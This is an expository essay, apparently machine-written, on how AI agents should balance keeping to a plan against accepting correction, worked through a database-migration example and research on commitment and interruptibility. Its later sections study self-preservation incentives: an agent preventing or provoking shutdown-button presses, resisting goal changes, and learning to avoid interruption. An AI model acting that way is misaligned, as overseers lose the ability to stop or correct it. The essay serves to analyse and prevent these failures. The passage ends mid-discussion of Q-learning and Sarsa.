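# Firm plans in AI agents and openness to correction in conversation

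## What it means to hold a plan and to accept a correction

People use language models in two main ways. As a chat assistant, a model answers one message at a time and waits for a reply. As an agent, it works on a task over many steps, sometimes for hours, using tools such as a code editor or a browser and mostly without human input. An agent gets further if it treats most of its decisions as settled and reasons from them, a habit known as commitment. But a person talking to a chat assistant expects a good objection to change its answer.

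Often the same model has to meet both demands. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, merged its chat product with Cowork, which lets users hand over whole tasks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic merges its chat and agentic products into one AI assistant*, calls the result a single Claude interface. Anthropic's announcement, *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude*, offers to do the work and also promises the user, "You keep the final say." How a model can work steadily through a long plan and still leave the final say with the user depends a good deal on what the user says to it.

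### Four messages to an agent at work

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to move its customer records out of one old database table into two new ones, and then to delete the old table. Programmers call such a job a migration. Forty steps in, the agent has written the copying script, rehearsed it on staging (a copy of the system for trial runs) and changed half of the company's code to read from the new tables. Then its user writes one of these:

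- "Are you sure?"
- "The staging log shows duplicate keys."
- "Keep the old table after all."
- "Stop."

"Are you sure?" is an empty challenge, an objection that carries no new information. A sensible agent would give its reasons for the plan, perhaps after a quick check, and continue the work. Abandoning the migration would be unsupported yielding, which means dropping an answer or plan because someone objected, even though the objection gave no reason to. It would also create a lot of rework, since half the code already reads from tables that the agent added and would have to remove.

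The message about duplicate keys is evidence against the agent's plan. A key is the value that identifies a row, such as a customer number, and two rows with the same key suggest that the script has copied some customers twice or given two customers the same number. The agent should pause the copying, read the log and repair the script if the duplicates are real. It need not accept the user's diagnosis without checking, because the log might date from an earlier failed rehearsal. Changing a plan because a message supplied evidence against it is rational updating, while continuing despite that evidence is stubbornness.

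Bayes' rule determines how much each message should change the agent's confidence that the script is correct. The odds that it is correct after a message equal the odds before the message multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability of the message if the script is correct divided by its probability if the script is faulty. If the agent starts out 90 per cent confident, its odds are 9 to 1. If a report of duplicate keys is twenty times likelier with a faulty script, the report lowers the odds to 9 to 20 and the confidence to about 31 per cent. If the user is equally likely to ask "Are you sure?" whether the script is correct or faulty, the ratio is 1 and the confidence should stay at 90 per cent.

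In practice, such a question usually carries a little information. If a database engineer asks it one and a half times as often about faulty scripts as about sound ones, an agent that was 90 per cent confident in its script should drop to about 86 per cent. That is reason to check the script again, but hardly to undo forty steps of work. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) apply the same standard to language models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They give a model advice of a stated accuracy and compare its change in confidence with the change that Bayes' rule prescribes.

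A user who says "Keep the old table after all" is changing an instruction, not making a claim about the script, and doesn't have to justify the change to the agent. The agent may point out that two sets of customer records will stop matching, but should then leave the table where it is. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's statement of how it wants its models to behave, gives the same guidance for a similar case. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way the model disagrees with, the model can voice its concerns but should try to fix the bug the user's way. OpenAI's comparable document, the Model Spec, warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Under that guidance, OpenAI's model GPT can raise a consequence the user has overlooked, but it may not treat its prediction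 of what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) divides changed instructions into additions, revisions and retractions. The message about the old table is a retraction, since it withdraws part of the original request. "Also record who last edited each row" would be an addition, and "I meant the supplier records" would be a revision, which corrects a mistake in the request. These types differ in how much finished work remains usable. Keeping the old table cancels one future step and leaves the forty completed ones intact, whereas switching to supplier records would make most of them useless. An agent that restarts the whole job after either message follows the new instruction, but in the first case it needlessly discards finished work.

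An agent should stop when someone entitled to give that order tells it to, even if the agent is right that the migration is going well and the user is wrong to worry. A system is interruptible if a human can stop or redirect it without the system resisting or learning to avoid interruption. Corrigibility is the broader property of accepting correction, modification or shutdown by those responsible for the system, without obstructing them. Askell and colleagues allow a model to express strong disagreement with a stop order, but not to lie or commit sabotage to keep going.

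It matters who is entitled to correct an agent, because agents read a lot of text that nobody authorised as an instruction, and the word "stop" on a web page has no authority. Askell and colleagues use "principals" for the people whose instructions a model should give weight to, such as the business that builds a product on the model and the product's users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command that includes the Spec itself and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

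If an agent halts in the middle of writing a record, it may leave the record damaged, so a clean halt can include finishing or undoing that one write and reporting the state of the tables. It should include little more than that, because an agent that first completes "the current phase" hasn't stopped. Askell and colleagues also worry about half-finished work, but in connection with a model's own misgivings. They compare the model to a surgeon, who should decline a troubling operation beforehand instead of breaking off partway through, because incomplete actions can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. An agent with doubts about the migration should therefore raise them at step one if it can. The comparison doesn't justify continuing at step forty after the user has ordered a halt.

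Calling an agent "firm" or "responsive" tells a listener very little unless the speaker names the kind of message the agent is responding to. An agent that carried on unchanged through all four kinds would be steady under the empty challenge, stubborn about the duplicate keys, disobedient about the old table and unsafe after the stop order. Users could also complain that the same agent both gives in too easily and is too stubborn, if it dropped its plan at "Are you sure?" but kept copying after a report of duplicate keys.

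Real messages can also be hard to classify. "I don't think we should be deleting that table" could be a doubt or an instruction. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which accompanied the October 2026 version of the Spec, calls for good judgment in situations that instructions don't explicitly address, together with faithfulness to human intent and oversight. The agent cannot easily undo the deletion, so good judgment here would probably mean holding off on it, asking what the user meant, and continuing with the rest of the task in the meantime.

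### Two settings and two kinds of training

Reconsideration means reopening a settled decision and weighing the alternatives again. This is easy in chat, because the model only has to write a few more paragraphs, nothing outside the conversation has changed, and the person can read the new answer before acting on it. For an agent it gets harder with every step, because later work depends on earlier choices and the agent's actions change files and databases. An agent that reopened the layout of the new tables at each step would never finish. But mistakes also do more damage when an agent makes them. A wrong assumption at step twelve of the migration can go unnoticed until step forty, so a correction at that point matters more than the same correction in chat.

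Developers shape behaviour in the two settings with two kinds of training, both of which start from a model that has already learned to predict text. In preference training, people read two replies to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. The developer fits a second model, the reward model, to these judgments, so that it assigns each reply a score $r$. A common form of it sets the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B at

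$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of being preferred, and a reply that leads by two points has a probability of about 88 per cent. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more frequent, to train the language model to give high-scoring replies. Some variants skip the separate reward model or replace the human judges with an AI, but the training still relies on comparisons between replies.

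Agentic training is reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks with tools. The model attempts a task many times in a test environment, and an automatic check scores each attempt, usually by whether the model completed the task. For code, the check may run a set of tests. The training algorithm then makes the steps of successful attempts more likely. In the simplest version, each attempt gets one score at the end, which applies equally to every step, so training reinforces a needless detour in a successful attempt as much as the decision that made the success possible.

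Either kind of training could plausibly teach a model to yield or to persist. In preference training, a judge who has just objected to an answer may prefer the reply that concedes, especially on a point the judge cannot check. If this happens in enough comparisons, the model is rewarded for conceding whether or not the objection is right, and it learns to back down when asked "Are you sure?" However, judges who know the subject would give a needless concession a lower score, and judges who prefer confident prose might teach the model to stand its ground even when it is wrong.

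Agentic training may make a model more persistent, because attempts in which it keeps reopening its plan tend to run out of time. If no person ever interrupts during training, the model also gets no practice in handling objections, and if an interruption did end an attempt early, the model would lose its reward. The same training should also favour rational updating on evidence from tools, because tools constantly return errors, and a model that ignores one, such as a message about duplicate keys, fails the tests. It is hard to predict from the reward alone whether a model trained this way would treat a user's sentence like an error message or like a distraction from the task. All of these effects are hypotheses, and developers have to measure the trained models to learn which of them hold.

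### Beliefs, plans and values

Calling a model "stable" conflates at least three things that can be stable. A belief is something the model takes to be true, for instance that no two customers share a number. A plan is a set of decisions about what to do, such as to copy the records, check them, switch the code over and then delete the old table. Values are what the model cares about or prioritizes across tasks, such as honesty towards its user or care with other people's data.

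An agent's beliefs, plans and values can change independently. When the user decides to keep the old table, the agent changes its plan but has no reason to change its beliefs about the records. When the agent learns that the duplicate keys are only in test rows that the script discards, it updates its beliefs and can keep its plan. Neither event should change its values. An agent that reliably accepts stop orders needs at least one very stable value, which is respect for those orders. Askell and colleagues want a model to keep this disposition even when it is confident in its own reasoning, and even when someone tries to argue it out of the commitment. A model can therefore be open to correction in its plans because it is firm in its values. The dispute over firm agents is about beliefs and plans.

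### Four views and three factual questions

There are four competing views on whether one disposition can suit both agent work and conversation. The first is that an agent should settle on a decision and keep to it unless something important changes. Philosophers and computer scientists have built formal theories of this policy. Defenders of interruptibility instead give priority to the human's power to halt or redirect the system at any time, however good the agent's reasons for continuing. Others believe an agent can follow one rule in both settings, which is to revise in response to reasons but not pressure. They think this would also counter sycophancy, the broader and often measured tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The last view is that an agent should persist more in agent work and be readier to reconsider in conversation.

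All four can agree about much of the migration, including the stop order. They disagree largely about how models in fact behave, and the most basic question is whether giving in too easily is the opposite of stubbornness or a separate fault. If the two are ends of one scale, training against either pushes a model towards the other, and a developer can only pick a point on the scale, perhaps a different one for each setting. If they are separate, a model can have both faults or neither, and a single rule looks attainable. Kumaran and colleagues began their work from the apparent paradox that models can seem overconfident in their first answers yet excessively doubtful once someone challenges them.

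Commitment to a plan does little harm if an agent deep in a task still acts on the log report and the changed instruction, but it is dangerous if the agent doesn't. Zou and colleagues point out that people naturally want to look at partial results, correct errors and revise their goals while a long task is running. To accept a correction, the agent has to change what it does next, not just acknowledge the correction politely. Preferably, it also keeps any finished work that is still valid.

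It also matters whether training for agent work changes how a model behaves in chat, because such carry-over would make it harder to get different behaviour in each setting from one model. Without it, developers could train for each setting more or less separately. Askell and colleagues write that Anthropic expects narrow training often to have broad effects on a model's understanding of what it is. In their example, a model that learns always to recommend professional help, even when this does the person no good, may come to see itself as the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to. Similarly, a model that learns to push through obstacles in a test environment might come to treat a person's objections as obstacles too.

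## The case for agents that settle a decision and keep to it

Thinking takes time, and the world may change while an agent thinks. The philosopher Michael Bratman and the AI researchers David Israel and Martha Pollack built a theory of planning on these two facts in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988). They point out that standard decision theory describes an ideal agent that could work out at every instant which available action has the highest expected value. A real agent that tried to do this would often finish calculating after the facts it relied on had changed.

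Plans spare an agent most of this work. Someone who has decided to attend a meeting can think about how to get there, ignore anything that would make them miss it, and arrange the rest of the day on the assumption that they will go. In the database migration, an agent that has decided to use two new tables can likewise move on to how to split each record, ignore the option of adding columns to the old table, and write code that reads from both new ones. It loses these benefits if it keeps reconsidering that decision. Bratman and colleagues therefore want plans to be "relatively resistant to reconsideration and abandonment". In later work, including *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman counts stability over time among the norms of rational planning.

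Stable plans don't have to be detailed. People often decide what to do and leave how to do it for later. Someone might decide to buy a book today without deciding whether to pay by card. Similarly, a coding agent can commit to two tables at step one and wait to choose the copying order until it knows how large the old table is, which leaves it with fewer early decisions that it may need to change.

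Bratman and colleagues propose that an agent decide which new ideas deserve attention by using a filter, which screens out options that conflict with its existing plans. To save effort, the filter must take much less computation than full deliberation. They also propose an override, a set of conditions under which the agent reopens a plan despite the filter. An override that is too sensitive makes the agent reconsider at every surprise, while one that is not sensitive enough leaves it unresponsive when events depart seriously from what it expected. Any setting will produce some mistakes. The agent may waste time reconsidering the choice of two tables only to keep it, or it may dismiss a simpler layout that it would have adopted if it had stopped to think. Defenders of commitment accept that an agent will miss some improvements, because looking for all of them would take more effort than they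 are worth.

### When an agent may drop a goal

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, define an agent's commitment by the conditions under which it can drop a goal. In their theory, a fanatically committed agent keeps a goal until it believes it has achieved the goal or never can. An agent with a relativized commitment may also drop the goal when it believes some further condition holds. For an assistant, a designer could make that condition "the user no longer wants this".

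Their companion article, *Intention Is Choice with Commitment*, opens with a story that shows why the further condition matters. An owner asks a household robot called Willie for a beer, and Willie agrees but then does something else. The manufacturer makes the robot more committed. The next time, the owner hears which brand is coming and says "Never mind", but Willie brings the beer anyway. After more repairs, Willie smashes the last bottle on purpose, because its specification lets it drop any goal that has become impossible. In the same ways, a coding agent could abandon the migration for other work, delete the old table after the user has asked to keep it, or break its own script so that it can drop the task as impossible.

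In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) express such differences in a logic that represents belief, desire and intention (BDI) separately. They define three commitment strategies, shown here in simplified notation. The symbol $\varphi$ is the intended result, in this case deleting the old table, and U means "until".

| Strategy | Formula | The agent intends the deletion until |
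|---|---|---|
| Blind | $\text{INTEND}(\varphi)\ \text{U}\ \text{BEL}(\varphi)$ | it believes the table is gone |
| Single-minded | $\text{INTEND}(\varphi)\ \text{U}\ (\text{BEL}(\varphi) \lor \lnot\text{BEL}(\text{possible }\varphi))$ | it believes the table is gone, or no longer believes it can delete it |
| Open-minded | $\text{INTEND}(\varphi)\ \text{U}\ (\text{BEL}(\varphi) \lor \lnot\text{GOAL}(\text{possible }\varphi))$ | it believes the table is gone, or no longer has the deletion as a goal |

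The strategies differ in how an agent responds when the user writes "Keep the old table after all". A blind or single-minded agent would still delete the table, because the message neither deletes it nor makes deletion impossible. An open-minded agent can comply, provided the user's wishes determine its goals. "Are you sure?" gives none of the three agents a reason to stop. The report of duplicate keys changes an agent's beliefs about the copied records, but an agent following any of the strategies can repair its script and still intend to finish the migration.

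An agent can also give up part of a commitment. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (2020) separates commitment to a goal from commitment to a time for achieving it. If the user wants to check the new tables over the weekend, the agent can keep its plan to delete the old table but move the deletion from tonight to Monday.

### Bold and cautious agents

None of these theories specifies how sensitive the override should be, so researchers turned to simulations to find out. Pollack and Ringuette's *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990) described a simulated robot in an unpredictable grid world, where it earns points by carrying tiles to holes that appear and disappear while it works. Kinny and Georgeff's *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991) used a simplified version to compare bold agents, which finish one plan before they make another, with cautious agents, which reconsider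 at every opportunity. It varied how fast the world changed and how long planning took. Bold agents generally did better in slowly changing worlds, cautious agents improved relative to them as the world changed faster, and longer planning times favoured bold agents.

Schut and Wooldridge (2001), in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, ran a similar comparison on a grid where the agent scores by reaching holes. They measured effectiveness, the agent's score as a share of the highest score it could have achieved. When planning took no time, the bold agent was more effective in worlds that changed slowly, but the cautious agent overtook it once the rate of change passed about 28 on a scale from 1 to 80. When each plan took four time steps to make, the cautious agent's effectiveness fell the most, because it made a new plan after every move.

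Schut and Wooldridge also built an adaptive agent, which decides at each step whether to reconsider. It divides the average distance to a square on the grid by its estimate of how many holes have appeared since it last deliberated. It carries on if its current target is closer than the result, and deliberates if the target is further away, because one of the new holes may well be nearer. For example, if the average distance is ten squares and the agent estimates that four holes have appeared, the result is 2.5, so it would carry on towards a hole two squares away but deliberate if the hole were six squares away. When planning took no time, this agent beat both the bold and the cautious agent at every rate of change. When planning was slow, it was about as effective as the bold agent and needed far fewer moves.

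*Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes an experiment in which commitment did even better. It used a richer Tileworld, where the agent had to refuel and could earn extra points by matching tiles to the shapes of holes. Pollack tested 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. The most committed agent beat the least committed one at every rate, although the difference was not statistically significant in the slowest and fastest worlds. Its advantage grew as the world sped up, then shrank. Pollack attributes this to the fact that a faster world offers more options for an agent to waste time on, but also makes each missed opportunity matter more. Beyond a certain point, extra commitment brought no further improvement.

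In Schut and Wooldridge's experiments, agents that often reconsidered their plans did better when planning took no time and the world changed fast. In Pollack's experiment, frequent reconsideration never helped, probably because reasoning took time. A database migration resembles the conditions that favour keeping to a plan, because a model needs time to think through a new design and the tables change little unless the agent changes them, though the user may well be the least predictable part of the job.

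### When thinking again is worth the time

Schut and Wooldridge took their method from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat deliberation as one more action, with a benefit and a cost in time. A simple rule follows from that idea. Let $p$ be the chance that a better plan exists and that the agent would find it by thinking again. Let $g$ be the gain from switching to that plan, after subtracting any rework, and let $c$ be the cost of deliberating. With probability $p$ the agent gains $g$, and otherwise it keeps its plan and gains nothing, so the expected gain is

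$$p \times g + (1 - p) \times 0 = p \times g$$

The agent should reconsider when $p \times g > c$.

Suppose that a better layout for the new tables would save 60 minutes ($g$) and that rethinking the layout takes 2 minutes ($c$). The agent should reconsider only if its chance of finding a better layout ($p$) is above $c/g$, or about 3.3 per cent. If $p$ is 1 per cent, the expected gain is only 0.6 minutes, so the agent should keep its current layout. Reopening the question at each of forty steps would take 80 minutes, more than the better layout could save. Then the user writes, "The billing team had trouble with split tables last year." If this raises $p$ to 30 per cent, the expected gain is 18 minutes and the agent should reconsider.

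The dispute is then about how far an objection should raise $p$, which can be calculated with Bayes' rule. To raise $p$ from 1 per cent past the break-even point, an objection must be at least 3.4 times as likely when a better layout exists as when none does. To raise it to 30 per cent, the objection must be about 42 times as likely. An "Are you sure?" that is 1.5 times as likely raises $p$ only to about 1.5 per cent. The expected gain from a two-minute check is then only 0.9 minutes, so the agent should answer the question and carry on. But if the agent had started at 3 per cent, the same question would raise $p$ to 4.4 per cent, and the check would be worthwhile. A firm agent therefore needs a realistic idea of how good its plan was before anyone objected.

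The seriousness of a mistake matters as much as its likelihood. If deleting the old table too early would take two eight-hour working days to put right, $g$ is 960 minutes, and even a 1 per cent chance of a mistake justifies more than nine minutes of thought. So the same agent can reasonably refuse to reconsider the layout at step twenty and still stop to check everything just before the deletion.

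The rule is hard to apply because estimating $p$ and $g$ is itself a kind of deliberation. An agent needs cues that are quick to check, such as whether a message contains a fact it didn't already have. The quantities also affect one another. Schut and Wooldridge's adaptive agent became less committed as planning took longer, although longer planning would seem to be a reason to reconsider less often. They explain that more can happen in the world during a long planning period, so it is better to start replanning sooner.

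An agent may also keep a plan after the reason for it has disappeared, without anyone raising an objection. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) discusses simulated fighter pilots that choose a defensive attack when enemy planes outnumber their own side. If an enemy plane flees and a pilot doesn't update its count, the pilot keeps fighting defensively even when its side is no longer outnumbered. One remedy is for the system to record which facts each subtask depends on and cancel the subtask when one of them changes. The migration agent could note that its layout assumes a unique number for each customer. If it then received a report of duplicate keys, it could identify the affected decisions and leave the others alone.

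### Asking a model to commit

Developers now ask for commitment mainly through prompts, the written instructions a model receives with its task. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes a sample instruction to "choose an approach and commit to it" unless the model encounters "new information that directly contradicts your reasoning". Anthropic offers this instruction for Claude Opus 4.6, which may deliberate so long that its responses become slow and expensive. It recommends testing such advice before applying it to other models.

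The exception works like Bratman's override, but it is stricter than the $p \times g$ rule. The remark about the billing team makes a better layout fairly likely but doesn't directly contradict the agent's reasoning, so a model that took the instruction literally would carry on and forgo an expected net gain of 16 minutes. However, the instruction is mainly about a model's private deliberation, and Anthropic doesn't present it as a policy for answering users. The guide also includes a sample prompt that tells the model to be as persistent as possible on long tasks, and another that tells it to ask the user before dropping a database table. An agent can follow both if it keeps working but checks with the user before any step it can't undo.

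OpenAI's advice to developers now puts less emphasis on persistence. The sample instructions in its 2025 guide to GPT-5 told the model to continue until it had fully resolved the user's request, and to make a reasonable assumption when uncertain rather than hand the task back. In its 2026 *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, OpenAI explains that older prompts often prescribed too much of the process because earlier models needed more help to stay on track. It tells developers to keep words such as "ALWAYS" and "NEVER" for rules without exceptions, and to write decision rules for matters of judgement, such as when to ask a question or keep iterating. The guide's suggested prompt has a section on when to retry, ask or stop.

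One of the guide's sample prompts has the model ask for clarification only if the missing information "would materially change the answer or create meaningful risk", which is close to testing whether $p \times g$ exceeds $c$. The same prompt tells the model to acknowledge an error plainly when someone points it out, and to focus on fixing it. That works well if the person is right, but the prompt doesn't mention checking whether they are.

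A prompt leaves the model to judge at each step which information justifies reconsidering a plan. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, looked for more explicit mechanisms in eight families of general agent software and forty-two specialised systems. They credit the older BDI designs with preventing goal drift and endless replanning. Some current systems implement parts of those designs, but they found none that combines lasting intentions with rules for reconsidering them and the authority to change the agent's method as it works.

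### Finishing a task and replanning it

Most benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, also encourage commitment. A typical benchmark gives an agent a fixed task, lets it work without human input and scores the result. An agent that gives up early or keeps reopening its plan will tend to lose points. But when the user writes nothing after the task begins, an agent that would ignore later messages gets the same score as an otherwise identical agent that would heed them. A developer who chooses between models by such scores could unknowingly pick the one that ignores users. Benchmarks such as Zou and colleagues' add user interruptions to fill this gap.

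Completion scores are also a poor measure of how well an agent replans when conditions change. *CostBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gave ten models travel-planning tasks that they could solve with several sequences of tools, each with its own cost. The models had to find the cheapest sequence. In five-step tasks under fixed conditions, GPT-4o returned the correct answer 90 per cent of the time but matched the cheapest sequence in only 14 per cent of cases. GPT-5 matched it in 96 per cent of five-step tasks and 75 per cent of eight-step tasks, while its completion rate stayed at about 92 per cent.

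Liu and colleagues then introduced disruptions in the middle of the task. In some runs, the agent received a notice that a tool had become unavailable or that the user's preferences had changed. In others, costs changed or tools disappeared without a notice. Changed costs lowered the rate of exact matches the most, by about 20 percentage points for GPT-5 and almost 40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the hardest version, GPT-5 found the cheapest sequence only 35 per cent of the time. An unavailable tool altered the best route more than new costs did, but it lowered these two models' rates by only about 5 to 10 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that a silent change is harder because the model has to detect it before it can replan. Changed preferences also lowered the scores of every model they tested in this way, so a notice doesn't guarantee that an agent will revise its plan well.

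These results don't separate excessive commitment from poor planning. A model may take the changed costs into account and still choose the wrong new route, and an exact-match score counts a slightly more expensive route as a complete failure. *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) isolates persistence better, because the models had only two options. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 chose between two imaginary planets 250 times, and each choice won or lost 100 coins. At first one planet paid off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The prompt included a warning that the better planet might change several times, but the models got no notice when the odds later became even or reversed.

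After a loss, people in the comparison data switched planets about half the time, Gemini and GPT-5.2 switched 21 to 24 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek switched less than 4 per cent of the time. But a single loss is weak evidence that a planet is the worse choice, because even the better planet loses one time in five. If the only possible odds of winning are 80 and 20 per cent, a player who is 90 per cent sure of a planet should still be 69 per cent sure after one loss. A second loss reduces this to 36 per cent, so the player should then switch. Staying with the wrong planet after the odds reverse is therefore better evidence of rigidity. After a reversal, people chose the old favourite about 3 more times on average, Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose it 7 to 11 more times, and DeepSeek chose it 20 to 27 more times.

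Much of this doesn't show in the total score. When the changes came in random order, Gemini won 136 times in 250, almost as often as the people, who won 137 times. Wang and colleagues required the models to answer with a single letter and no explanation, so a model that can write out its reasoning might adapt sooner. The leading developers have also replaced the models tested in both studies with stronger ones. The experiments still show that a model can finish its tasks and earn a good score while responding slowly to change, so developers have to test separately for slow responses.

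### Users who change the goal

A critic could object that this argument treats the user as just another changing part of the environment. Unlike a hole in Tileworld, a user has the authority to decide what the agent is supposed to achieve. The objection is sound for instructions, since "Keep the old table after all" replaces the goal itself. An agent that applied the $p \times g$ rule to that message using the old goal might conclude that complying wasn't worth the effort.

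Defenders of commitment can answer with Cohen and Levesque's relativized commitment. The agent intends to delete the table only as long as the user wants it deleted, and drops the intention without any calculation when the user withdraws the request. The $p \times g$ rule then applies only to the choice of means, such as the layout of the new tables. On such questions, a user's objection is evidence, and its weight depends on what the user knows.

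An agent committed to a plan should still read its messages. In the control loop that Schut and Wooldridge describe, even a bold agent takes in new information and updates its beliefs on every cycle, before it decides whether to deliberate. Reading a message takes very little time, and asking the user a question will often take less work than redoing the plan or carrying on with the wrong one.

This answer depends on the agent's beliefs about what the user wants, and those beliefs can be wrong. An agent that misreads a message, or decides that the user will later be glad of the deletion, still believes that the condition for its commitment holds, so it will carry on. Stop orders are harder still for the theory because they should work even if the agent believes, perhaps correctly, that the user would on reflection want the migration finished. A commitment that ends only when the agent's beliefs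 change can't guarantee that.

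## The case for letting a human interrupt or redirect the system at any time

Supporters of interruptibility argue that people should be able to stop an agent at any time because the agent itself may be mistaken. If it has misread what its user wants, its reasons for continuing come from that same mistake. A stop order that works only when the agent agrees would therefore fail when people need it most.

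Developers don't have to specify everything people value before they can build an agent that halts on request, whatever it believes. For this reason, Nayebi (2026) describes corrigibility as a comparatively neutral safety target.

### Why a goal is a reason to avoid interruption

An agent may resist a stop order simply because stopping makes it less likely to reach its goal, even if it has no survival instinct. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) applies the same reasoning to changes of goal. Suppose an agent maximises one score and its programmers want to replace that score with another. The replacement would nearly always lead to a lower result on the current score, so the agent has a reason to prevent it, even if it knows that the programmers chose the current score by mistake. In the database migration, an agent that cared only about finishing would count both "Stop"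 and "Keep the old table after all" as setbacks. Persistence makes this worse if, as *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) warns, the agent treats a human's order as one more obstacle to overcome.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the arguments for expecting agents to resist shutdown prove much. An agent can have several goals, including respect for people's wishes, and staying switched on may serve one of them while violating another. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something foul it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to because the order changes which option it prefers. Thorstad's main target is the claim that agents would resist shutdown even when they were about to cause an existential catastrophe. Supporters of interruptibility need only the weaker claim that training an agent solely to finish tasks gives it some reason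 to keep going. Developers then have to make sure that a stop order outweighs that reason.

### What a corrigible system must do

According to Soares and colleagues, a corrigible agent must let its programmers alter it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct it when it creates other agents, so a coding agent that starts several helpers has to make sure a stop order reaches them too.

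To study the problem in miniature, Soares and colleagues imagine an agent with a shutdown button and look for a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes, with five properties:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no reason to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands as well.
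5. Otherwise, it pursues its ordinary goal.

An obvious method is to score the agent on its task if nobody presses the button and give it a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does. The reward is hard to choose. Suppose the task is worth 10 and the programmers will press the button with probability 0.5. By spending effort worth 1, the agent can lower that probability to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9. The table shows the expected score of each choice.

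| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the agent tries to stop people from pressing the shutdown button. If it is too high, the agent tries to get itself shut down, perhaps by alarming its programmers. The agent leaves the button alone only when the reward matches the value of the task. Setting the reward this way is called utility indifference.

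Soares and colleagues reject penalties for deception or for blocking the shutdown button, though penalties look simpler. An agent that still wants to keep its programmers from correcting it would search for methods that the penalties don't cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a cooling element to counteract the heating coil. They would rather build an agent that never has the incentive to resist correction, but they knew of no utility function with all five properties.

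A more recent approach trains agents to have no preference about how long they operate. Thorstad discusses experiments by Cullen and colleagues (2026) in which simulated agents collect coins on a grid and can reach a button that prolongs the game. The training rewards an agent for choosing short and long games equally often and for collecting as many coins as it can in a game of either length. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that this neutrality makes them pass up coins they could have collected in a longer game, no matter how many there are. A coding agent with the same disposition might be easy to stop but indifferent to whether it had enough time to do the job properly.

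### Interruptions that don't distort learning

An agent can learn to avoid interruption without reasoning about it if interrupted attempts earn less reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates this with a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to get it out of the rain, so the trip earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for a trip from 1 to 0.5, which is less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the human didn't intend to teach it that.

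Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of an event in its environment. Let $\pi$ be the agent's own policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, and let $\pi^{INT}$ be the policy that the interruption imposes, such as standing still. After a history $h$ of actions and observations, the function $I(h)$ determines whether an interruption should begin, and $\theta$ is the probability that it takes effect. The agent then takes action $a$ with probability

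$$\theta I(h)\,\pi^{INT}(a \mid h) + (1 - \theta I(h))\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

If every interruption took effect from the start, the agent might never explore some situations and so never learn how to act in them. Orseau and Armstrong therefore start with a lower $\theta$, the probability that an interruption takes effect, and let it rise towards 1 over time.

They define safe interruptibility by what the agent eventually learns. Let $V^{*}_t$ be the future reward of the best possible policy from time $t$ on, assuming that nobody interrupts again, and let $V^{\pi}_t$ be the future reward of the agent's own policy under the same assumption. In the stronger version of the definition, the agent is safely interruptible if

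$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left(V^{*}_t - V^{\pi}_t\right) = 0$$

even though people kept interrupting it while it learned. This has to hold for any rule about when to interrupt and any imposed behaviour. A safely interruptible warehouse robot goes back outside after each shutdown, and the human has to fetch it again the next time it rains.

Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, differ on this test. Both keep a table of values $Q(s, a)$, which estimate the long-run reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, they move the estimate towards a target made up of the immediate reward $r$ and the discounted value of what comes next:

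$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next, while Sarsa uses the value of the action $a'$ that the agent takes, even if an interruption forced it.

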